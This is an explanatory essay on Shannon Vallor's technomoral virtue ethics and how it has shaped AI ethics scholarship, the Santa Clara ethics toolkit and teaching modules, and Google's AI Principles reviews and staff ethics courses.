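# How Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtue ethics has influenced AI ethics practice and institutions

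## Vallor's framework and how AI ethicists have received it

Technomoral virtue ethics is an approach to the ethics of technology that the philosopher Shannon Vallor set out in her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*. She argues that living well with powerful, unpredictable technology depends on character traits that people acquire through practice, such as honesty, courage and practical wisdom. Vallor wrote the book at Santa Clara University in California and later took a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. She also contributed to a free ethics toolkit for software teams, worked at Google as an AI ethicist, and became co-director of BRAID, a publicly funded British programme on responsible AI (developing and using AI ethically and accountably). This record shows that she is influential, but not how much of her influence is due to the framework, to Vallor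 herself, or to the growth in ethics programmes of every kind over the decade.

Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families. Deontology starts from rules and duties, consequentialism from the results of actions, and virtue ethics from good character. The best-known Western source of virtue ethics is Aristotle, though Confucian and Buddhist thinkers developed their own versions. On all of these accounts, nobody is born virtuous, and people become honest or brave by acting that way until it is second nature. The point of doing so is human flourishing, which for Aristotle meant living well with others. In a 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Vallor said that someone with a pattern of harmful behaviour cannot excuse it by saying "that's not who I am", because what people repeatedly do is who they are.

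### From habits to practical wisdom

The book grew out of changes Vallor noticed when smartphones and Facebook arrived, both in how her students met and talked to each other and in her own daily habits. If habits form character, as virtue ethicists hold, then a technology that changes habits on this scale also changes character, whether or not its designers meant it to. Ethics therefore cannot just be a standard that people apply to finished products, because those products are already shaping the character of the people who apply it.

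The effects of a single new technology are hard to foresee, and the combined effects of several are harder still. Vallor calls this condition "acute technosocial opacity". As the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, she thinks it severely limits any theory that depends on predicting consequences or writing moral rules in advance. She turns instead to practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, which is the ability to act well in situations that no existing rule covers. Because problems such as climate change and new pathogens cross borders, she also wants an ethic that people in very different cultures could share.

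A weakness of this argument is that if the future is too opaque for rules, it may also be too opaque for anyone to know which traits will serve people well. Vallor partly accepts this. According to an online summary of the book, *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, she offers her list as a starting point, open to revision as technology changes.

To build the list she compares the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions. They disagree about what a good life looks like, and she does not try to reconcile them. She looks instead for resemblances in how each tradition expects people to improve, and finds seven elements of moral self-cultivation:

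- moral habituation, or repeating good actions until they come readily;
- relational understanding, or seeing oneself as a person with particular ties and roles;
- reflective self-examination;
- intentional self-direction of one's own moral development;
- perceptual attention to moral salience, or noticing what matters morally in a situation;
- prudential judgment, or choosing well among the available means to a good end;
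- appropriate extension of moral concern, or caring about the right beings to the right degree, which Vallor considers the hardest to cultivate.

The twelve technomoral virtues are justice, courage, honesty, humility, self-control, care, empathy, civility, magnanimity, perspective, flexibility and technomoral wisdom. Most of the names are ancient, and Vallor adapts them to technological life. Raicu (2016), in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, reported that Vallor defines courage as "intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of emerging technology, and magnanimity as moral ambition and leadership in technology policy, research, design and use.

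Philosophers have questioned parts of Vallor's list of virtues. The Notre Dame reviewer observed that flexibility and perspective look more like features of every virtue than separate virtues, and proposed adding discretion about sharing information and the resolve to keep one's moral bearings among people who see things differently. The reviewer also thought Vallor overstated how new the situation is, since farms, factories and ships shaped character long before phones did. Howard Curzer's *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018) responded to her invitation to revise by suggesting eight ways in which technology must transform the virtues.

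Ordinary ethical review can be based on rules or outcomes. Suppose a team at a messaging company has built a feature that writes replies to friends' personal messages. Under a rule-based approach, the team checks the feature against its obligations, such as whether users have agreed to let software read their messages and whether recipients have a right to know that a machine wrote the reply. Under an outcome-based approach, the team estimates the time saved and the number of embarrassing drafts, then weighs one against the other across all users.

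A team thinking in Vallor's terms would ask what the feature trains people to do. Someone who regularly sends machine-written condolences gets less practice at finding words for a grieving friend, and Vallor sees care as a skill that needs practice. The team would also have to ask what sort of team it becomes by shipping every Friday out of habit. These questions don't have yes-or-no answers, but they might lead the team to limit the feature to arranging meetings, an option it would probably never have considered from the consent check and the time estimate alone. It would still need both of those checks, because caring people can also break privacy law.

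Vallor sees a different main danger in her second book, *The AI Mirror* (2024). In 2016 she worried about technologies that wear away particular habits, such as attention or caregiving. In an interview with Nautilus about the later book, she described AI as a threat to people's confidence that they can reason and decide at all. AI automates thinking, and it is accompanied by a popular claim that human minds are prediction machines too. This threat is much more serious for her framework because practical wisdom holds the other virtues together, and people who doubt that they can judge well have little reason to practise judging.

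The first step of Vallor's argument is that technology erodes moral skill, a process she calls "moral deskilling". This is plausible, but researchers have barely begun to test it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a literature made up mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews, with a few systematic syntheses. The review does cite a quasi-experimental classroom study whose modest result fits the idea that AI displaces human contact and reflective work.

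### What AI ethicists have done with it

The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff applied virtue ethics to a narrower group, the people who build AI. He circulated his framework as a preprint, *AI virtues* (2020), and published a revised version in a journal in 2022. He complained that AI ethics had become an exercise in writing principles that nobody enforces. He argued that knowing about ethics does little to change conduct, citing studies that found that ethics professors behave no better than other people and that principles had no significant influence on software developers' decisions. He concluded that AI ethics should work on practitioners' dispositions as well as on ethics codes.

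Hagendorff collected the recurring principles from existing surveys of AI ethics guidelines and asked which character trait would lead a person to fulfil each one without being told to. He found that four traits covered all of these principles. A just developer, for instance, would want to avoid discriminatory outputs whether or not a guideline demanded it.

| Basic virtue | Examples of the principles Hagendorff assigns to it |
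|---|---|
| Justice | Fairness, non-discrimination, bias mitigation, inclusion |
| Honesty | Transparency, explainability, openness, acknowledging errors |
| Responsibility | Accountability, liability, replicability, considering long-term consequences |
| Care | Safety, privacy, avoiding harm, well-being, sustainability |

He also added two "second-order" virtues, prudence and fortitude, to counter what psychologists call bounded ethicality, the biases and pressures that stop people from acting on values they sincerely hold. Prudence deals mainly with a person's own biases, and fortitude with pressure from peers, bosses and money.

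Hagendorff owes Vallor less than their shared vocabulary suggests. In the preprint he cites her alongside six other works for the claim that people can acquire technomoral virtues, then derives his own list without using hers. By 2022 he was calling her approach arguably the most important virtue-based one in the ethics of technology, but he had not changed his derivation. Justice, honesty and care appear on both lists, and his prudence and fortitude are close to her wisdom and courage. The lists differ most in their origins. Hagendorff reverse-engineered his virtues from guidelines, so they will tend to share the guidelines' omissions, and Vallor told the Carnegie Council that AI principles concentrate on limiting harm and lack a vision of what technology should be for.

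The works from 2025 and 2026 that draw most directly on Vallor are conceptual. The clearest example is Graeff's (2025) *Civic Virtue among Engineers*, an essay for a University of Notre Dame magazine. Graeff, who teaches at Olin College of Engineering, wants engineers to see themselves as professionals with civic duties. He finds the account of virtue in earlier work on civic professionalism out of date for a world of opaque technical systems, so he updates it with four of Vallor's twelve virtues, including humility. His use of the framework is substantive, since her virtues support his argument better than Aristotle's could.

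Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) argue in *The dark side of technomoral life* that writing on AI ethics dwells on virtue, flourishing and progress and neglects how people go wrong, a subject Vallor also developed less fully. Using examples from university research, they extend her vocabulary with a matching concept of technomoral vice, which describes how technology can corrupt the people who use it. The concept fits Vallor's premise that technology shapes character through habit, since habit can also produce bad character. A team reviewing a product may find it easier to recognise a vice the product encourages than a virtue it fails to support.

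Other researchers adopt Vallor's general approach but not her virtues. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) credits her with popularising virtue ethics for emerging technology, but draws its virtues from Catholic Social Teaching. It presents a set of design patterns, which are reusable answers to recurring design problems. A follow-up, *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026), applies the method to large language models and documents five patterns. In interviews, the researchers showed these patterns to technology researchers and practitioners, with the virtues removed to avoid biasing the answers, and asked what good each might do. This is a sensible test of whether the patterns look useful, but it cannot show whether Vallor's virtues, or any others, improve a design process.

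The most detailed workplace study of AI virtues uses Hagendorff's list and only cites Vallor. Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe (2025), in *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, brought together seven employees of a Dutch bank: four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert. An outside facilitator led them in a two-and-a-half-hour discussion of how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime. They worked from one colleague's experience with a customer who had an Arabic surname, had donated to an Islamic foundation and had called about a frozen account. Procedure required the colleague to tell her that the freeze was terrorism-related and transfer the call. The colleague felt this was wrong and consulted a manager, who changed nothing. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

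Each participant then imagined being that employee and said what they would feel, think and do. One data scientist would have sympathised with the customer but accepted the procedure. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it. Wilders and colleagues conclude that the session cultivated practical wisdom and fortitude, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They worked from written minutes, read the virtues into the discussion afterwards, and did not check whether participants later acted differently at work. By virtue ethics' own standards, one afternoon is also far too short to form a habit. The study does document professionals reasoning carefully about a case that their procedures had treated as routine.

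For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 employees at five British technology firms. They also describe their approach as virtue-ethical. They cite Vallor when defining vice as a trait that hinders flourishing, but their subject is company values. Employees said these values can guide conduct when colleagues visibly live by them. This study and the one at the bank would both be included in a count of Vallor's citations, though neither depends on her framework.

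### Vagueness, individualism and power

The most common complaint about virtue ethics is that it does not tell people what to do. The Notre Dame reviewer admired the book but found that it leaves most of the content of the virtues undetermined, and Vallor writes that people have never been less certain what honesty looks like. A developer who wants to be honest could reasonably ask whether that means publishing the training data, labelling the output, or telling a manager that the launch date is impossible.

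Vallor replies that precision is not possible. She describes the book as a strategy for coping with an opaque future and compares the virtues to a blind man's cane, which helps its user move forward without showing the road. The reviewer suggested a more modest defence, that a general scheme can give people from different cultures a shared vocabulary for arguing about character, even if they never agree on a single ethic. Hagendorff, facing the same complaint, answered that engineers already have technical methods for fairness or privacy, and that virtue gives them the motive to use those methods. Critics say much the same about the alternative, AI principles, which Wilders and colleagues, following the scholar Luke Munn, describe as often too vague and contested to guide anyone.

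Still, the bank study supports much of the objection. From a single discussion of one case, the researchers extracted both the view that empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal and the view that empathy should be kept to a minimum. Wilders and colleagues welcome such disagreement as a source of moral learning, and it may be one. But the bank still needs a procedure for the next frozen account, and appealing to care and justice will not settle which view that procedure should follow.

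A second objection is that virtue ethics improves individuals, but the problems are collective. Vallor has conceded much of this. When the philosopher Don Howard proposed in 2018 that she extend the framework to civic virtues, such as a community's habit of questioning its own aims, she embraced the idea and said she was unsure whether an organisation can have a character. She went further in the Carnegie Council interview, saying that most ethical theories, Western and Confucian alike, offer an ethics for individuals, which "doesn't cut it" when problems cut across nations and need collective decisions. She said we don't have an ethics that works at that level and "desperately need" one.

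She still thought character mattered. Later in the same conversation she pointed out that Aristotle began with a shared good life and worked back to the traits people would need to live it, so individual virtue was never the final goal. That is a fair reading of Aristotle, but the practical difficulty remains, because a community can know that virtue serves it without knowing how to change the incentives its members face.

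By the following year she was emphasizing those incentives. "Society doesn't run on moral heroism," she told Danya Sherbini of the Chicago Policy Review in *Has technological innovation lost the plot?* (2023). She argued that heroism helps individuals resist a broken system but does not make a good system work. Her example was data protection. A company can follow every privacy rule and still have every reason to extract and sell personal data, only more carefully. She wanted policy that rewards other business models, and said that those in power and those who put them there must bring it about. This is compatible with the 2016 book, since legislators and voters need practical wisdom too, but it means that training engineers in the virtues can be only a small part of the remedy.

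The sharpest challenge comes from Kate Crawford, a scholar of the politics of AI. Vallor reports her as arguing that people need to talk about power and do not need ethics. The context is ethics washing, the use of ethical language or procedures to look responsible without changing conduct. An early review of Vallor's book, excerpted on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, made a related criticism. It praised the book highly but noted that Vallor's account of change through self-cultivation leaves out political and economic resistance from people with an interest in the status quo.

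In the Carnegie Council interview, Vallor answered Crawford by arguing that separating ethics from power surrenders the word "ethics" to the companies that emptied it of meaning. Philosophers have treated the two together since Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates disputes the claim that justice is whatever the powerful say it is. Without ethics, nobody can distinguish legitimate power from illegitimate power, and politics comes down to who is strongest. She also conceded that today's ethics lacks the concepts to deal with power as it now exists, and that corporate interests have largely captured the means of holding power to account.

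Her answer is hard to dispute philosophically, because anyone who objects to how a company uses its power is already making a moral claim. Crawford's point still holds as a claim about priorities. The bank employee who took the call noticed that something was wrong, doubted the procedure and raised it with a manager, which is roughly what Vallor's practices are meant to teach. But only people who were not on the call could change the procedure.

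## The Santa Clara toolkit and its use in teaching

In 2018, two years after *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor turned from individual character to company procedure with *Ethics in Technology Practice*, free materials for training engineers and designers inside technology companies. She wrote it with Brian Green and Irina Raicu, who direct the technology ethics and internet ethics programmes at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Omidyar Network, an investment firm established by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, funded the work. Its representative Paula Goldman called the grant "an experimental intervention with engineering talent in large tech firms" in Santa Clara University's *Ethics in Tech* (2018), reasoning that the people who write the code are among those best placed to affect future products.

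The Santa Clara toolkit is a set of seven exercises at the centre of a collection that also has a workshop guide, an overview of ethics, case studies and a sample workflow. Vallor, Raicu and Green wrote in *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics* that they tested some of the content in a workshop at X, the Alphabet subsidiary formerly called Google X. They revised the overview in May 2024, mainly to add newer concerns such as deepfakes and the working conditions of people who label data for AI. The original, *Ethics in Technology Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018), says that ethics includes becoming "more noble and excellent", which they changed to becoming more "morally wise and trustworthy" in the revised *Overview of Ethics in Tech Practice*.

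### What a team does with the seven tools

Vallor's is the only name on the toolkit page. In *Ethical Toolkit*, Vallor explains each exercise and illustrates it with an invented company, lettered A to G.

Ethical risk sweeping borrows from cybersecurity, where companies regularly attack their own software to find its weaknesses. A team searches for ways its product could seriously harm people or provoke moral controversy, and repeats the search on a schedule even when the last sweep found nothing. In one example, teams at Company A, which makes health wearables, hold a sweep at the proposal, prototype and beta-testing stages and again after the product ships. Everyone must bring some risks to the meeting, such as the chance that a fitness tracker feeds obsessive self-monitoring.

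Pre-mortems and post-mortems deal with failures that build up from several small mistakes. In a post-mortem, the team works out what went wrong without assigning blame, as a hospital does when it reviews an unexpected death. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines before launch that the project has failed ethically and works back to the likely causes, including why nobody would have acted. In one example, Company B, a games maker, reviews an expensive flop and discovers that its staff had foreseen every ethical problem. Their warnings had no effect because teams communicated poorly and managers rewarded "cohesion".

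To expand the ethical circle, a team lists everyone its product will affect, including people who would never buy it, and asks whose interests it has assumed without consulting them. In one example, Company C is designing an app to help young autistic people in social situations, but none of its designers is autistic. The designers meet autism activists and care professionals, and learn that many autistic people do not want treatment and would prefer everyone else to be more accommodating. The company continues with the app, but rethinks which features would help and keeps consulting.

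For case-based analysis, the team finds earlier products that raised similar issues, compares them with its own, and decides which solutions will carry over. For example, Company D is building a virtual assistant for executives. It can set aside problems that arose when children used earlier assistants, but privacy matters more because executives handle sensitive data. Giving the assistant a female persona is also more problematic in an office where people remember the stereotype of the female secretary.

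The fifth exercise is remembering the ethical benefits of creative work. A team asks why it is building the product, whether customers will be better off, and what it would sacrifice to do the job properly. Vallor warns against letting the exercise turn into self-congratulation. At Company E, where staff have grown cynical, the leaders change some policies before calling a meeting about values, because they expect employees to dismiss a meeting on its own.

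To "think about the terrible people", a team asks who will want to abuse or weaponise the product, who will use it with "alarming stupidity", and which features reward them for doing so. The team then tries to remove those rewards.

Closing the loop means that, once the product is in use, the company sets up ways to learn how it affects people and makes named staff responsible for acting on what they hear. For example, Company G learns from local charities that attackers are using its newest product to target an ethnic minority. A vice-president orders an update that suspends the feature in that region, and the company asks the charities whether this has worked.

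### The child-tracking collar

Vallor illustrates the exercise about terrible people with an invented business, Company F, which makes baby monitors and home security devices. Its designers propose putting tiny radio tags in children's shirt collars so that parents, babysitters and daycare workers can follow each child's location on an app. A child can press hard on the tag to send an alert to the adult's phone. The designers picture a carer bathing an elderly parent while the children play safely upstairs or in the yard.

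Early in the design process, the company requires the designers to imagine how people could misuse the device. They realise that some neglectful carers would leave young children at home alone, because the app would text them if a child left the house or called for help. They also notice that the tags keep transmitting outside the home, so networks of predators could use the signals to map unattended children in the neighbourhood. A buyer could also hide a tag in the collar of a spouse, a teenager or an enemy. The designers conclude that the device is "profoundly flawed and unsafe", and set it aside until they can restrict it to appropriate uses.

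A good security engineer would probably have spotted the risk from predators without any training in ethics. The neglectful carer is more interesting and closer to Vallor's philosophy, because the product works exactly as intended and makes an ordinary person worse at looking after children. But Vallor wrote both the danger and the decision, so the case illustrates how the exercise should go but doesn't show that it works. It also leaves out commercial pressures on Company F, such as a launch date or the argument that a rival will sell the collar anyway.

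### How much virtue ethics is left

The toolkit keeps much of Vallor's account of how people become good but very little of her account of what good people are like. She expects engineers to strengthen their ethical judgment "with repetition and habit", and compares the ability to spot risks to a muscle. Pre-mortems exercise what she calls moral imagination, and the toolkit treats human flourishing as the purpose of good design. Several exercises resemble her elements of moral self-cultivation. Risk sweeping is practice in noticing what matters morally, post-mortems are a kind of self-examination, and expanding the circle extends moral concern to more people.

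Vallor does not point out these parallels in the toolkit, though, and she does not present any of her twelve virtues as a trait engineers should acquire. The word "virtue" appears once, in a remark that positive thinking can turn from a virtue into a vice. A consequentialist could use most of the exercises unchanged, since so many of the questions are about who might get hurt.

The companion guide, *Ethical Lenses* by Vallor, Raicu and Green, gives virtue more space, but only as one of six perspectives. The others are rights, justice, utilitarianism, the common good and care, and the guide then discusses ethical traditions beyond the West. A team using the virtue lens asks which habits its product will encourage in users, whether it will weaken any important human skill, and whether future technologists should copy the team's way of working. Vallor and colleagues think this lens is probably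 the best for understanding social media's effects on news. They argue that being able to read an article on a social network wronged nobody, but that people's civic habits gradually changed.

Offering several theories makes sense for a workshop, because a company can use the exercises without first deciding between virtue ethics and utilitarianism. So a company's use of the toolkit is poor evidence that it has adopted technomoral virtue ethics.

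### Incentives and "ethics vaporware"

Vallor thinks a company has "little more than ethics vaporware" if it lacks formal procedures and rewards for ethical practice, even if it has a values statement, a chief ethics officer and compulsory ethics training for new staff. "Vaporware" is industry slang for a product that a company announces and never delivers. She argues that companies get the behaviour they reward, so leaders who reward other things cannot claim surprise when well-meaning employees produce a disaster. She wants each company to decide who analyses reports of harm, who must act on them in the next round of design, and who answers for ethical design overall. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics similarly concedes in *What Are These Materials?* that no single training session can change an organisation's culture and habits.

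This view is much more institutional than critics of virtue ethics might expect. Vallor wants managers to credit good use of the tools in performance reviews, but an engineer who brings three risks to every meeting because her bonus depends on it may not learn to care about those risks. This would not have troubled Aristotle much, since he thought people first acquire good habits through upbringing and law and come to value them later. Whether performance reviews can have the same effect is an empirical question, and there is some reason for doubt. The World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design* (2020), a white paper on how organisations can encourage responsible uses of technology, warns that material rewards can "crowd out" people's own motivation to behave well.

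The foreword to that paper also names *Ethics in Technology Practice* as an example of institutions identifying best practices. This is a weak endorsement because the Forum produced the paper with the Markkula Center and the consultancy Deloitte, and the Center's executive director, Don Heider, co-signed the foreword. The foreword's only other example is a service that Deloitte sells.

The paper's main argument is also awkward for virtue ethics. Drawing on social psychology, the paper argues that people overrate personality and underrate situations when they explain behaviour. The World Economic Forum therefore recommends changing people's work environments instead of "relying solely on their personal character". Its suggestions include pre-mortems and ethical lenses, as ways to direct employees' attention and shape how they interpret a situation. If the exercises worked, their success could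 therefore be taken as support for either virtue ethics or the view that character matters much less.

Most of the evidence that companies use the toolkit comes from its makers. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Helping Build Ethical Technology*, Green said that more and more organisations were hosting presentations or customising the materials, and that "we're making a real impact". The Center did not name the companies or describe any product that changed. Google, one known adopter, based a staff training programme on the toolkit. By Vallor's own standard, the important evidence would be whether these companies also changed what they reward, which a count of workshops does not show.

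### What toolkits leave out

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined the assumptions behind AI ethics toolkits in general. In May and June 2021 they searched Google as a practitioner might, using phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit", and followed up references in research papers. They found 57 candidates and kept 27, aiming for variety and leaving out classroom materials and toolkits with little sign of use. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. They read each toolkit to identify who was meant to do the ethical work, what that work involved, and how it was supposed to bring about change, then grouped the relevant passages into themes. Because they studied documents, their results show what toolkits offer but not how teams use them.

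Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists, even when their documentation also described fairness as a social problem. Many recommended consulting the people a system affects but gave little guidance on how. They also encouraged employees to raise concerns but largely ignored who has the power to act on them. Only one, Design Ethically, included resources for workplace organising. Wong and colleagues concluded that toolkits should treat ethics as a problem for collective action.

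The Santa Clara toolkit was not in the sample, and some of the criticism does not apply to it. It contains no code, and every exercise is a discussion or a company procedure. The companion guide explains ethical theories at length, which almost none of the 27 toolkits in the sample did. Vallor gives teams specific questions about consultation, and in the Company C example outsiders change a design, although the designers still choose whom to invite and what to do with the advice. She also challenges business priorities, devoting part of the toolkit to attacking what she calls the "Friedman Fallacy", the view that companies owe the public nothing beyond obeying the law while they maximise profit. Elsewhere she uses the usual commercial arguments, as when Company D's planning saves it from "a PR disaster".

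The criticism about power fits the toolkit much better. Vallor recommends anonymous feedback and clear responsibilities, but a company's leaders have to grant these, and in all seven of her examples the company does the right thing by the end. The toolkit has no exercise for an engineer whose manager knows the collar's dangers and wants to sell it anyway. It also would have offered the Dutch bank employee no next step after the manager declined to act.

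### In the classroom

Vallor's teaching materials predate the toolkit, and the first also predates her book. The Markkula Center launched it in September 2013 as a free module on software engineering ethics. Accredited American engineering programmes had been required to cover ethics since 2000, but as the Center explained in *The Revised Version of "Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics" Is Now Live*, most students who studied it at all did so in a separate course, often through cases that had little to do with software. The module was meant for ordinary programming courses. Vallor and Narayanan say in *An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics* that neither instructors nor students need training in philosophy.

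Vallor added modules on data ethics and cybersecurity ethics in February 2018, with funding from Accenture Labs. By the time the Center revised the software module, 35 professors had obtained permission to use it. According to Raicu's *New Teaching Modules on Data Ethics and Cybersecurity Ethics*, more than 100 had done so by the 2018 launch, in the United States and 16 other countries. These are counts of permissions, and some of those instructors may have used only one case or none of the material.

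Dickinson College in Pennsylvania spreads the software module over two sessions of its computer science senior seminar, according to its course pages. For the first session (*RD14*), students read the first half, send the instructor their written answers to its questions, and prepare to discuss a case called LifeDesign. For the second (*RD15*), they finish the reading and consider a case about Google Street View.

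The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *What We Are Doing with #EthicalCS at Santa Clara University* (2019) describes how Shiva Houshmand used the cybersecurity module in two sections of a computer security course in autumn 2019. For homework, students read two short cases and wrote down whether the people in them had acted ethically, knowing that Houshmand would mark them on effort. In the next class, Raicu introduced five ethical lenses, one of them virtue, and small groups used them to reconsider one of the cases. Asking for a verdict first was a good idea because students could then see what they had missed. In a survey at the end, students generally said they had enjoyed the discussion and that the lenses had helped them find more issues.

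Vallor also suggested ten learning outcomes for this kind of teaching, including recognising ethical issues, identifying the people affected and defending a technical choice with sound reasons. Students are meant to understand virtue as a concept and apply it as a theory, but becoming more honest or courageous is not one of the outcomes. This is reasonable for a class that lasts an hour or two.

The Center's largest survey went to 107 academics who had downloaded at least one module, and 51 replied. Over 95% of respondents found their module useful, 90% planned to use it again, and 48% spread it over several sessions. Their most common request was for more cases. These are good results for a free teaching aid, though instructors who disliked a module had less reason to reply. Neither survey tested whether students reasoned better afterwards or behaved differently at work, and no published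 study of the modules appears to have done so.

Evidence from other character-based courses is thin as well. *Integrating Character Formation into an Introductory Engineering Design Course* (2026) describes how Duke University built named character traits, and reflection on them, into a required first-year course with over 300 students. Elsewhere, instructors who added lessons on virtue to a foundational computing course surveyed their students before and after it. Answers to the fixed-choice questions showed little growth, but in written answers more than 80% of respondents were positive about the effect on their resilience and collaboration. Students' own reports are weak evidence about character, and in this survey the two kinds of report were inconsistent.

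Santa Clara's School of Engineering now has a much longer programme, Engineering and the Good Life, named for Aristotle's idea of flourishing. Its director, Matthew Gaudet, told Grush (2025), in *"Engineering and the Good Life" at Santa Clara University*, that when he arrived in 2018 the school had one ethics course, which about 40% of its students took. It now offers a sequence of four, and final-year students must write a chapter on the social and ethical effects of their design projects. Gaudet does not credit Vallor's framework, but a programme that returns to the same questions over several years is closer to her idea of habit than a single class could be.

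Every course in the programme has a waiting list. The sociologist Erin Cech found that with each year of technical courses, engineering students become less inclined to see their work as serving the public good. Gaudet plans to measure the programme's effect by testing whether it counteracts that decline. As of November 2025, the research was still in progress and no student who had taken the whole sequence had graduated.

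## Vallor's work at Google and what became of it

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees objected to Project Maven. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) describes Maven as a Pentagon research project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google had been drafting principles since 2017, according to Frey's *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020). The final version listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and included pledges not to build certain kinds of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

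Vallor started the following month. Google's *Shannon Vallor*, a profile on its research site, lists her first role as consulting AI ethicist to Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations. She helped Cloud set up reviews of its projects against the principles. In December 2018 she also became a visiting researcher with Google's new Responsible Innovation team and one of its "Advanced Technology Advisors". She developed ethics workshops and self-study modules for staff. She worked half-time, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Professor Shannon Vallor*, and left in 2020 for the University of Edinburgh.

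### How Google reviewed its projects

By December 2018 three groups were reviewing AI projects at Google. The Responsible Innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave specialist advice. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases and those that affected several products. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months.

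Any employee could ask for a review, and the reviewers also searched planned research and customer deals for risky projects. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) explains that the reviewers took the principles in turn, looked for similar cases they had already decided, and worked out changes with the project team. They considered how severe and how likely the best and worst outcomes were. If a case was still too difficult, the executive council could change the project significantly or stop it. Several reviews of text-to-speech software went to the council, which decided not to release such models as open source because of the risk of misuse.

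Google Cloud had two committees of its own, one for new products and one for custom work. Frey, a Cloud director, wrote that she had tried to draw up an ethics checklist and found it impossible, because the right decision depended on how the technology, the data and the use combined. Her reviewers built up "case law" instead. This is close to what Vallor means by practical wisdom, and to the toolkit's exercise in case-based analysis. But Frey mentions neither Vallor nor virtue ethics, and the idea of working from precedent could have come from law.

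Google's work on facial recognition shows how a review could make a product narrower and safer without preventing its sale. In 2018 Google decided not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Media companies still wanted to search their film and video archives for famous faces, so Google Cloud developed a more limited product called Celebrity Recognition. It commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit organisation, which warned that customers could use the product for surveillance. Google then restricted it to vetted customers, defined "celebrity" narrowly, stopped customers from adding other faces, and let celebrities opt out.

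### The ethics course

In the last quarter of 2018 Google launched a staff course called "Tech Ethics in Practice". It was the most direct route from Vallor's writing into the company, because Google modelled the course on the Santa Clara materials. Engineers usually took it alongside colleagues from legal, sales, policy and other departments. They studied the AI Principles, discussed cases, and learned whom to ask for advice. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, the company then began making a video version with four modules:

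- concepts and history;
- how ethicists think about technology;
- lenses and frameworks for making decisions;
- techniques for applying tech ethics at Google.

The version for leaders was closer to Vallor's own priorities. It taught managers to reward responsible work through incentives, performance measures and formal processes, which is her remedy for "ethics vaporware". Google also gave this version to senior staff who advised on the most difficult reviews. Google has not reported whether any of these leaders later changed what they rewarded.

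Google later added a separate course on spotting and escalating problems under the AI Principles. Its attendance figures are much larger, but they aren't evidence of Vallor's influence.

| Date | Tech Ethics in Practice | AI Principles training |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Over 100 | Not yet launched |
| Mid-2019 | About 200 in person, over 50 of them senior leaders | Not yet launched |
| July 2020 | Over 800 | Over 2,000 in a pilot; 5,000 Cloud staff in a compulsory version |
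| Later in 2020 | No figure | Over 10,000 |
| 2022 | No figure | Over 32,000 |

In mid-2019 Google hoped that thousands of employees would take the video version of Tech Ethics by the end of the year, but Business Insider India reported a total of just over 800 the following July. The compulsory course for Cloud staff reached 5,000 people soon after its release, probably more because of the requirement than because it was a better course.

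In 2022 Google cut the four-part self-study course to a single part in response to staff feedback, as it explained in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. The shorter course is harder to reconcile with Vallor's view that people become good through long practice, though it may well have suited busy employees.

All of these figures measure attendance, and nearly all of them come from Google. They do not show whether engineers who took the course designed anything differently afterwards. Google also chose which reviews to describe in public, and it did not specify which ideas or objections were Vallor's. Vallor has not supplied these details either, and the interviewer for FutureScot's *Artificial intelligence and why we’re a long way from building Skynet* found her "understandably guarded" about the details of her work there. Frey conceded a more basic problem, that alignment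 with the principles is often "unquantifiable".

### The Moral Imagination workshop

Google staff also developed Moral Imagination, a workshop that at first sight looks like another result of Vallor's influence. In it, a product or research team spends a day or two thinking about the ethics of its own work. The workshop centres on a "technomoral scenario", a story about a future in which a new technology causes moral problems.

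*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-play set in 2034. A Dublin company learns to steer rain clouds and ends a long drought in a country called Dryland. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away Dryland's topsoil, a neighbouring area is getting much less rain, and farmers in another country, Beeland, are losing their honeybees. Participants play farmers, activists, journalists, engineers and a United Nations spokesperson at a mock public hearing. They then discuss what each party owed the others, and who had agreed to let a company control the weather. In a full workshop, the team finishes by writing "responsibility objectives" for its own project, which it can add to its existing planning documents.

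None of three papers by the workshop's creators cites Vallor. Keeling and colleagues take the idea of the technomoral scenario from 2009 work by Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink, published seven years before *Technology and the Virtues*. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, base the method on the business ethicist Patricia Werhane's account of moral imagination, and a later paper also draws on the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. Vallor may have influenced the workshops informally, since they began in 2019, while she was at Google, but the shared word "technomoral" is not evidence that she did.

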